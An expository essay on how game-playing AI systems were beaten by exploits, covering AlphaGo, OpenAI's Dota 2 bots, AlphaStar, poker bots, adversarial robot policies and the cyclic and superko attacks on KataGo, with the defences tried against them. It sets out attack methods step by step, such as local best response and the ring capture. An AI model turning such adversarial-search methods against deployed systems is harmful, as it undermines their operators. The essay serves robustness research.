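OpenAI's figure also covers only successes, so it cannot show whether intervening helped. Suppose researchers intervene in 60 of 100 tasks and 30 of those succeed, while 25 of the 40 they leave alone succeed. More than half of the 55 successes involved an intervention, but the success rate was 50% with intervention and 62.5% without. The interventions may have been useless, or the researchers may have intervened in the hardest tasks and rescued many of them.

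OpenAI analysed ordinary work, in which researchers chose what to delegate to agents and when to step in. It did not randomly assign similar tasks to agents alone, agents with human help, and researchers alone, as a controlled comparison would. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out uncertain outcomes.

Even a randomised trial would need to define clearly what counts as an intervention. In a medical test, the graders decide what counts as a good answer, and the physician cannot change the question. The override arithmetic covers only the correction of mistakes, but a researcher who steers an agent may also be supplying a missing detail or asking for something different after seeing the first results.

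## Tricks that beat self-taught game programs, 2016–2019

A person working with a machine can help only where the machine makes mistakes. Between 2016 and 2019, opponents found such mistakes in game programs that had beaten professionals. These programs had learned largely or entirely through self-play, and most of them lost when an opponent did something rare or absent in their training games.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

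In self-play, a program practises only the situations that its own moves produce, so it gets no practice against a strategy that no copy of it tries. More games help only if some of them differ from earlier ones. According to OpenAI (2019), its program for the video game Dota 2 had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years by April 2019. Human players still found plans that it handled badly.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why copies of a program rarely discover a good new strategy. Suppose a program for the war game StarCraft II has learned to fight with ground units. When it tries aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. Aircraft become effective only after a long sequence of correct steps, which random experiments almost never produce.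 The program therefore never faces a skilled air attack.

Self-play can also make a program forget. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (October 2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A program that prefers rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, because each choice beats the one before. One remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to train against a mixture of all earlier versions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Training against older versions helps a program retain strategies it has learned, but doesn't expose it to strategies that no version has played.

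### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo was partly protected from this problem because it learned to imitate human players before improving through self-play. In March 2016 it won the first three games of its five-game match against Lee Sedol in Seoul. Lee, playing White, won the fourth.

On move 78, Lee wedged a stone between black stones in the centre of the board. DeepMind later said AlphaGo had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. This estimate did not measure how good the move was, but AlphaGo's search spent most of its effort on moves its network considered likely, so it had probably examined this one very little.

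AlphaGo replied with a mistake on move 79. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that the program had put its chance of winning at about 70% at that point, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. By then AlphaGo had made several moves while its estimate was too high. It never recovered, and resigned.

Professionals who later studied the position thought Black had a good answer to move 78. If so, Lee won because AlphaGo misjudged the move, which makes the game an example of a blind spot.

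Lee found the move during the game, without a copy of the program to practise on. He lost the fifth game, and one win can't show whether he could have repeated the trick. In May 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in all three of their games.

### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one hero, while computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base and towers guard the path. In 2017 OpenAI built a bot for the one-on-one version, in which a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. The bot taught itself, starting from random play, without using human games or search.

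OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports how its bot did against professionals during one week in August. On Monday the bot beat a player called Pajkatt 2–1, losing a game in which he bought a magic wand unusually early. The wand let his hero recover health in the middle of a fight. In training, OpenAI had limited the bot to a few dozen sets of purchases, none of which included an early wand, so it had never fought anyone who had one so early. The bot was normally good at predicting who would win a fight, but Pajkatt, with the wand, lured it into attacking.

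OpenAI added the early wand to the training games. By Friday the bot had beaten Arteezy 10–0, Sumail 6–0 and the former world champion Dendi 2–0. OpenAI's announcement that day, *Dota 2* (2017), called the bot undefeated against Sumail, which was true only of the newest version. Sumail had won two of three games against the version from the day before.

Then members of the public played more than 1,000 games against the bot at a tournament venue, trying to beat it by any means. Three methods worked:

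- Luring the creeps: a player attracted the bot's creeps as they appeared and led dozens of them around the map. Without its creeps, the bot eventually lost its tower.
- Buying speed: two early items made the player's hero much faster than the bot's, enough for a quick first kill. The player then needed only one more.
- Early spells: a few strong players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five damaging spells in a short time.

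The first method fits the idea of a blind spot best, because it hardly requires fighting the bot. The last took a lot of skill, and OpenAI mentions only several players who managed it, rated between 6,000 and 7,000. More than 99% of Dota players were below 7,500 at the time. OpenAI does not report how many of the 1,000 games the bot lost, so we can't tell how often people beat it.

Self-play could fix a weakness when it also produced the trick that exploited it. Midway through the week, a new version of the bot began taking heavy damage at the start of each game to bait its copies into attacking too eagerly, although this looked like a fault. With further training, the copies learned to counter the bait. Self-play had not produced the early wand or the parade of creeps, so people had to discover those first.

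OpenAI thought it could fix the three exploits the way it had fixed the wand problem. For the five-on-five game, it expected to need a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

### MaNa's win against AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each.

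An earlier DeepMind blog post, *AlphaStar* (January 2019), shows that the conditions of those ten games favoured the program in two ways. Human players have to move a camera around the map to see details, but AlphaStar could read the properties of every visible unit at once. Vinyals, who worked on the program, said this was mostly to save computation. DeepMind also drew a different agent from a pool for each game, so what MaNa learned about one opponent might not apply to the next.

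DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera. After seven days of training, a prototype lost to MaNa in a live exhibition game. All of AlphaStar's wins had been recorded in advance, as Rock Paper Shotgun pointed out in *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*.

MaNa repeatedly flew a transport with a few strong units to AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its main army back to defend, and MaNa withdrew the transport before the army arrived. A good human player would have left a suitable defence at home, but AlphaStar kept turning its army around, which gave MaNa time to build the force that won the game.

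This looks like a blind spot, but the loss may have had other causes. The prototype had trained for less time than the agents that beat MaNa in December, which had two weeks of league play, and MaNa now had the experience of five games against AlphaStar. The camera may also have weakened the prototype. In January, DeepMind rated the camera version almost as highly as the one that saw everything and concluded that the wider view did not explain the earlier wins, but Vinyals and colleagues later found that the camera did make their agents weaker. DeepMind's January ratings also came from games against other AlphaStar agents, so they could not reveal a weakness against a tactic that those agents didn't use.

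### 7,257 games against OpenAI Five

OpenAI's five-on-five Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, lost its matches against professionals at the 2018 world championship. OpenAI then increased the total computing used to train it eightfold, and on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items that let one player control several units. The researcher Irpan (2019) noted that one ranking based on tournament results placed OG only 11th at the time.

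OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, in a trial called Arena, to find out whether anyone could beat the program reliably. OpenAI had switched off its learning, so it could not adapt, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five and that 29 of the teams won a total of 42 games. OpenAI Five therefore won 99.4% of the games, but its wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before the fighting began. Humans won 1.0% of the 4,117 games that the teams finished.

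The first human win came after 459 games, more than six hours into the trial. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*.

One team won ten games of Dota 2 in a row against OpenAI Five, repeating one method. Its players spread out and attacked along different paths, avoiding the large group fights at which the program was strongest. They killed the program's creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program could not easily break in. The players also used invisibility to escape or to attack buildings unseen, and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. OpenAI Five was slow to defend the central building of its base, whose loss ends the game.

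Luck is a poor explanation for ten straight wins against OpenAI Five. Even a team as strong as the program, which had just beaten the world champions, would do that only about once in 1,000 attempts.

There is little sign that the other winners had an equally reliable method. If one team won ten of the 42 games, the other 28 teams shared at most 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* puts the win rate of teams that won at least once at 24%, so even these teams usually lost. Players were sharing the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord throughout the trial, so if the method had been easy to carry out, more teams would probably have copied it successfully.

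Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said after the trial that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. The results support him, although four days is a short time to look. He acknowledged that further training could not improve some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items, because OpenAI had written fixed rules for them. He also acknowledged a weakness against invisibility, which he thought the program could still learn to deal with.

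### A simple opponent for poker programs

The public trial revealed only the weaknesses that people happened to find in four days. Poker researchers had already worked out how to search for weaknesses automatically. Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. In this game, each player has two private cards, up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and players can bet any amount they have.

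Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, so the leading programs solved a smaller version that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. They computed a strategy for this simplified game that was close to an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat on average. In real play, they matched each situation to the most similar one in the simplified game. The equilibrium's protection extends only as far as the simplified game matches the real one, so an opponent can profit from differences between hands or bets that the program treats as the same.

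Lisý and Bowling's method, called local best response, looks for such profits. It needs to know how the program under test would act with any hand. Before each of its own moves, it goes through these steps:

1. List the 1,326 possible two-card hands and give each a probability. At the start, all hands that don't conflict with the method's own cards are equally likely.
2. Update those probabilities after every action by the program. If it would raise with one hand twice as often as with another, a raise doubles the first hand's probability relative to the second.
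3. Deal out all possible remaining shared cards to find the chance w of winning against this mix of hands.
4. Value a call at w × pot − (1 − w) × cost, where the cost is what the player must add to stay in the game. Folding has a value of zero.
5. For each possible raise, calculate how often the program would fold, then work out w again for the hands with which it would stay.
6. Choose the action with the highest value, assuming that nobody bets again after this move.

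For example, suppose the pot holds 100 chips, a call costs 20, and the player has a 30% chance of winning. Calling is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16 chips. If the player instead raises by another 100, the program folds half the time, and the player wins the 100 chips in the pot. The program stays in with its better hands, so the player's chance of winning then drops to 20%. The raise is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 120) = 22 chips. The method therefore raises as a bluff, with a hand that will probably lose if the program stays in.

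This look-ahead is very short compared with a chess engine's, but it won heavily. The results below are in big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75, because the players take turns paying a full big blind and half of one.

| Program | Loss when the method could only fold or call | Largest loss found |
|---|---|---|
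| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Act1 2016 | 0.41 | 3.30 |

Every program Lisý and Bowling tested lost more than four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. Two of them, Slumbot and Act1, had come second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition. Less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three in their matches with each other. Lisý and Bowling did not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8.

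Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition but was less exploitable by this measure, meaning that it did better than Slumbot against an opponent dedicated to beating it.

The method still underestimates how much a perfect opponent could win. It is greedy and often bets too early. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won only 0.62 big blinds when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round, but 5.06 when it checked or called in the first two rounds and started betting in the third.

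Most of the loss came from grouping hands. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered very few bet sizes. The method lost to this program when limited to the same bet sizes, but won 2.40 big blinds per hand when allowed to use others.

A human player could not use local best response in this form, because it requires knowing what the opponent would do with each of 1,326 hands, and a player can't ask for that during a game. The test measures how large the weaknesses were, but not how quickly a person would find them.

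### Robots beaten by opponents that fall over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) gave their attacker less information. The attacker could play any number of games against a fixed opponent and observe its actions, but could not inspect the opponent's internals or query how it would act in other situations.

The opponents were simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play. In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a two-legged runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against this one runner, and it stopped the runner in 86% of games. Its training took about eight hours on four processor cores and used less than 3% as many steps as the runner's.

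The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground and twisted its body into odd positions, and the runner stumbled and fell without being touched. The two robots could see the positions of each other's joints, so Gleave and colleagues suspected that the sight of the contorted body was upsetting the runner's control of its own. They tested this by replacing what the runner saw of its opponent with a fixed picture of a blocker in a typical starting position. The runner's win rates were:

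| | Ordinary blocker | Blocker that falls over |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees its opponent | 53% | 14% |
| Runner does not see its opponent | 22% | 99% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but became almost unbeatable against the new one, which lay on the ground. The new blocker was therefore useless at physically blocking the runner, and had won only by affecting what the runner saw.

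Blockers that moved at random or lay completely still were also unlike anything the runner had trained against, but they won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the runner's losses. A program may cope with most strange behaviour and still fail against the particular kind that an attacker has searched for.

The attack was less effective when the attacker had to stay on its feet. In a sumo game between two-legged robots, falling over meant losing, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one opponent fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than an ordinary opponent did. It did even worse with four-legged robots, which had fewer joints to move into confusing positions.

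### More training and wider pools of opponents

Gleave and colleagues tried to fix the runner's weakness by training it against the first attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the runner then played badly against an ordinary blocker. When it trained against both kinds of opponent, it kept most of its skill, although the ordinary blocker won 57% of games, up from 48% before any retraining.

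A new attacker trained against either repaired runner won at least as often as the first had. However, it could no longer rely on confusing the runner from a distance, and won by lying where the runner would trip over it. Gleave and colleagues found this encouraging, and expected programs to become more robust if they trained against a larger pool of opponents, with new ones added continually, and spent longer on each.

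More training against the same kind of opponent instead raised a program's average strength. Irpan thought that once a program plays at a semi-professional level, reaching professional level is mostly a matter of training time. OpenAI Five fits this well, since the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost in 2018. But the team with the ten-game streak still found a plan that worked against the stronger version.

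DeepMind used a wider pool of opponents to train AlphaStar. By October 2019 its training league had three main agents, one for each of StarCraft's three sides, and nine exploiters. Three of the exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses, and the other six looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The exploiters did not have to play well in general. They were much like Gleave and colleagues' attackers, except that the main agents kept learning from their defeats. Over 44 days, DeepMind saved almost 900 versions of the league's agents as further opponents.

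The main agents also played more games against opponents they found hard to beat. If a main agent won a share x of its games against an earlier version, it was matched with that version with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Suppose p = 1 and the agent beats three earlier versions 50%, 90% and 100% of the time. The weights are then 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so the agent plays 83% of these games against the first version, 17% against the second and none against the third.

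Smaller experiments by Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the wider pool of opponents helped. An agent trained only against its latest version reached an Elo rating of 1519, almost the same as the 1540 reached by one that also played older versions. But the first agent had forgotten much more about how to beat its earlier versions. On average, its win rate against the one it did worst against was 46%, compared with about 70% for the second agent. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1824. In the full league, the exploiters that targeted the main agents became less successful over time, and the main agents did better against test opponents that followed human strategies missing from the league.

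The finished agents also ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server, while playing through a camera view and with limits on how fast they could act. MaNa said he could still spot some of their weaknesses.

These games were a poor test of whether someone could exploit AlphaStar as MaNa had in January. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, with 30 games for each of its three sides in the final evaluation, so opponents had little chance to study it or try the same trick twice. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. OpenAI Five's public trial was more demanding in that respect, because thousands of teams knew they were playing OpenAI Five and could return with a better plan.

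By using varied opponents, league training reduced forgetting and removed some weaknesses, as hoped, but the evidence does not show that it removed those a determined attacker would find. The three exploiters that targeted the main agents had limited time to find a weakness, because DeepMind reset them each time it saved a copy. The other six exploiters had a one-in-four chance of a reset at that point. A harder test would be to train an adversarial policy against the finished agent for as long as necessary, as Gleave and colleagues did with the robots and other researchers did with Go programs from 2022.

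## Two ways of beating a superhuman Go program, 2022–2026

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested KataGo, a Go engine that the programmer David Wu released in 2019 and that volunteers have since helped to train. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describes an opponent that plays Go like a beginner but beats KataGo in almost every game. Its wins exposed a fault in how KataGo judges positions. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, also beat KataGo, but he started each game with two extra stones. His result mostly shows how large a head start the best human needs.

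### The rules behind the attack

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board with 19 lines in each direction. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones there share six. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

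A group is permanently safe if it has two eyes, which are separate empty points that it completely encloses. The opponent can capture a group with only one eye by filling all its outside liberties and then playing in the eye. This doesn't work against a group with two eyes, because whichever eye the opponent plays in, the other is still a liberty. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a safe group is dead. Players usually leave dead stones on the board, because capturing them would waste moves.

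The game ends when the players pass one after the other. Under the rules of these experiments, each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second.

### Training an opponent for one program

The researchers could feed any position to KataGo's neural network and read its output, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but they did not use the network's internal numbers. They kept KataGo fixed while a much smaller network, the adversary, started from random play and learned from games against it. The adversary trained only on its own turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.

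An engine normally searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way the engine does. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves. These predictions were nearly exact when KataGo played without search and less accurate when it searched.

A program that loses every game has little chance to learn how to win, so the researchers started the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one each time the adversary won often enough. After reaching the network of June 2022, then KataGo's strongest, they raised its visits in steps from 1 to 131,072 per move.

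Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It took one corner and scattered dead stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, estimated on average that it was about 134 points ahead, and passed. The adversary then passed too, ending the game, and KataGo lost by about 86 points because the computer's rules counted the dead stones, as in the exploit that Timbers and colleagues found. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search but failed once KataGo examined 32 positions per move.

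KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style scoring. They then stopped KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose. The first adversary lost all 1,600 test games against this version.

Training again, this time against the patched KataGo, produced a second adversary with a different method. It also worked against KataGo without the patch:

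| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. At ten million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a fast home computer. Fifty games are too few to distinguish an 82% win rate from a 72% one, but both are far higher than any human could expect against KataGo by ordinary play.

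The adversary's training took about 2,223 GPU-days, each equal to one day of computation on a V100, a data-centre processor. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881, so the attack used about 14% as much computation. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate for KataGo to 21,681, which lowers the share to 10%. A version of the adversary with about half the training already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

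The adversary was weak against people. A novice among the researchers beat it as both Black and White. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Elo ratings cannot represent these circular results, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and a novice beats the adversary.

### The cyclic attack, move by move

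The researchers' Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, analysed the adversary's strategy in the games. In one game, KataGo played Black and examined 1,600 positions per move. The adversary opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage.

On move 20, the adversary began making a small group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played close to the edges, leaving the centre to KataGo. KataGo's stones spread around the small group until they joined up on the far side, forming a closed ring that players call a cyclic group.

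Starting at move 74, the adversary took more than 100 moves to surround the ring from the outside. A ring like this is in danger if it lacks two eyes and has no connection to a safe group. KataGo could have rescued it by connecting it to other stones or by capturing the group inside. On move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move that Pelrine thought even someone with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, and the adversary could then capture the whole ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover the points.

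In games like this, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it.

Wu's explanation is that the network overcounts the liberties of a group that forms a ring. The network passes information from each point to its neighbours, layer after layer, which lets it add up the liberties of an ordinary chain of stones. In a ring, the information can come back to where it started, and the same liberties can be counted again. A ring with three liberties might then look as safe as one with six or nine.

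Some evidence suggests that the fault is specific to rings. In a position from a real game, Wang and colleagues opened a ring by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most a point and did not change which groups were safe, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference was clearest in a few channels of the network's 26th layer, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels. Those channels may only pass on an error that begins earlier in the network, so the comparison does not prove Wu's account of the counting.

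Wu knew that Go programs misjudged rings, but rings are rare in normal play, and nobody knew that an opponent could produce them at will. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for three years without exploiting this weakness.

### Why more search only partly helps

Search can correct a bad evaluation if it reaches the capture. Wang and colleagues found the last position in each of ten lost games from which KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. It found a winning move in five with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

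The adversary adapted to deeper search. In games it won against KataGo at low visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, the average was 8.4. This is a form of the horizon effect, because a search that stops before the capture relies on a network that rates the ring as safe. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

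### An amateur plays the attack by hand

Pelrine then learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and the strongest program available there at the time. He also beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each examined 100,000 positions per move.

His win against KataGo shows how ordinary each step can look. By move 36 he had set up the group that would be inside the ring. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that completing the ring was KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned on move 210. While building the trap, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for capturing the ring to decide the game.

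Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. A professional with a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to anyone. The extra stones made his first step harder because they surrounded his inner group from the start. His encirclement also had gaps that KataGo could have used, but it still lost the ring and resigned on move 227.

Pelrine's results show that the attack is a general plan that a person can carry out without access to the opponent's network. People have since used it to beat several other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Pelrine's results don't mean he was the better Go player, because he was repeating one plan against a program that did not learn between games.

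The computer adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, while still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. But a program of its strength should not have won any of these games by normal play.

### Training KataGo on ring positions

In December 2022 Wu began to repair the weakness by starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. He chose many of these positions by hand and included similar groups with different numbers of liberties. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent.

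This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 400 games against the May 2023 network when that network used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The extra training adapted its attack to the repaired program, and its win rate against the June 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

Tseng and colleagues then tested a new cyclic adversary against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had a year of such training. The adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It almost always made the same shape inside the ring, probably because KataGo had learned to handle most other shapes.

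They also found an attack that did not use a ring. Go's superko rule forbids a move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. The adversary set up positions in which KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but here that would have repeated an earlier position. Because the recapture was illegal, one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search.

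In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits dropped from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then developed an adversary that made a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

### Repeated rounds and a different network

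Wu's training positions came from attacks that people had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by training KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, starting from the June 2022 network. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, with about 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest self-play. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

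By the end of its training in each round, KataGo won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had practised on, but it rarely reached 100%, although these adversaries were weak players. After the ninth round of defence, the ninth adversary still won 59% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

An adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits, using only 5% of the final defender's total compute. But it won just 4% at 4,096 visits, and another new adversary's win rate fell similarly. The rounds therefore gave KataGo some protection when it searched deeply.

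The protected network was also weaker overall. At 4,096 visits, the original June 2022 network beat the version with nine rounds of training in 66% of games, equivalent to a lead of about 115 Elo points.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the type of network caused the weakness. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods, layer by layer, and Wu had suggested that it might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. In a vision transformer, any part of the board can draw directly on information from any other part.

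They trained this program from scratch through self-play. They estimated that it reached the level of the top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, without new training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

This is good evidence that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. It is weaker evidence of how much computing an attack takes, because the new program had only 563 GPU-days of training and the adversary had more than four times as many in total. Tseng and colleagues also mention ResTNet, a 2024 program that combines the two kinds of network. It handled cyclic positions better but still made mistakes in them.

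The table gives the best cyclic attack on each version of KataGo. The attacker's compute includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

| Version attacked | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 97% | not tested | 10% |
| May 2023, ring positions | 47% | not tested | 13% |
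| December 2023, ring positions | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, ring and gift positions | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | not tested | 78% | 467% |

An amateur could avoid losing to any of these cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

The May 2024 network is the newest in these tests, so the cyclic weakness survived about a year and a half of targeted training. Tseng and colleagues left out the networks with a larger design that KataGo began releasing that month, because their software would have needed changes. These results do not show whether the weakness remains in the KataGo of 2026.

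### Does greater strength make a program harder to exploit?

Wang and colleagues argue that raising a program's average strength does not automatically improve its worst results. Tseng and colleagues say Go should be one of the easier settings in which to build a robust program, because an attacker can only make legal moves and every training game is already against an opponent trying to win. If robustness is hard to achieve in Go, they expect it to be harder in open-ended uses of AI.

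Partway through the original adversary's training, an early, much weaker KataGo network resisted it better than later ones did. The adversary was beating later networks that played without search by attacking large groups, which were often not rings, while its win rate against the early network was falling. The early network often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, much as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group. Pelrine's analysis suggests that it was no better at judging the danger. A stronger player normally gains by leaving out such moves, so later networks may have lost this accidental protection as they learned to play more efficiently.

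The experiments also give defenders some reason for hope. Training against a known attack took little compute and worked well. Over the nine rounds, defence took 282 GPU-days and attack took 5,114, or 18 times as many. If researchers could find new attacks with less compute, KataGo could train against many more of them. Wang and colleagues guessed from their training curve that an attack might need about 10,000 GPU-days to reach a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, several times what the original attack had used.

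Later attacks took more computing and were narrower than the one on the undefended program, but it is less clear that they kept getting harder. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days beyond the training it inherited, while the one for the December 2023 network had needed 1,098. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier run was slower because of its training schedule and an unlucky choice of attack. With so few runs, the computing needed for one successful attack is a poor measure of how secure the program was.

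A failed attack is also only weak evidence of safety. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before its training suddenly produced a method that worked against deep search. Someone who had stopped the run earlier might have concluded that KataGo was secure.

How far the argument applies outside Go is uncertain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Counting the liberties of a ring is a problem particular to Go, and other systems may not have a fault that is so easy to trigger. But the researchers did not know about this weakness until their method found it. The result therefore supports searching for such faults in other strong systems more than any estimate of how common they are.

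### Shin Jin-seo's match with two extra stones

The Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go) organised Shin's match against KataGo for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Lee had played on even terms, but Shin took Black and started each of the three games with two stones on the board.

International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* gives the results:

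| Date in July 2026 | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

In the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning rose above 99% before he made a serious mistake in the lower right corner. The second game was close and lasted almost five hours. In the third, he avoided complicated fights and concentrated on securing territory, and his estimated chance never fell below 95%.

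Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. This limit reduced the depth of its search, but the number of visits it reached depended on its hardware, which the reports of the match do not describe.

The two extra stones were a large advantage. The Korea Times reports that Shin began the third game with an estimated 99% chance of winning and a lead equivalent to 18.5 points. Such an estimate assumes play at the level of the engine that produces it, so it doesn't measure Shin's own chance of winning. His loss in the first game shows how easily a human can give away such a lead.

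Before the match, Shin said it was currently impossible to beat AI in an even game. Many experts thought one win would be a success, and some analysts had suggested a human might need six extra stones. Shin had studied KataGo for months. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, thought even three stones would have been difficult if human players had not spent the past ten years learning from AI.

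Shin said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and that his result did not compare with Lee's one win against AlphaGo. Two wins in three games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, so they give little reason to be more confident than he was.

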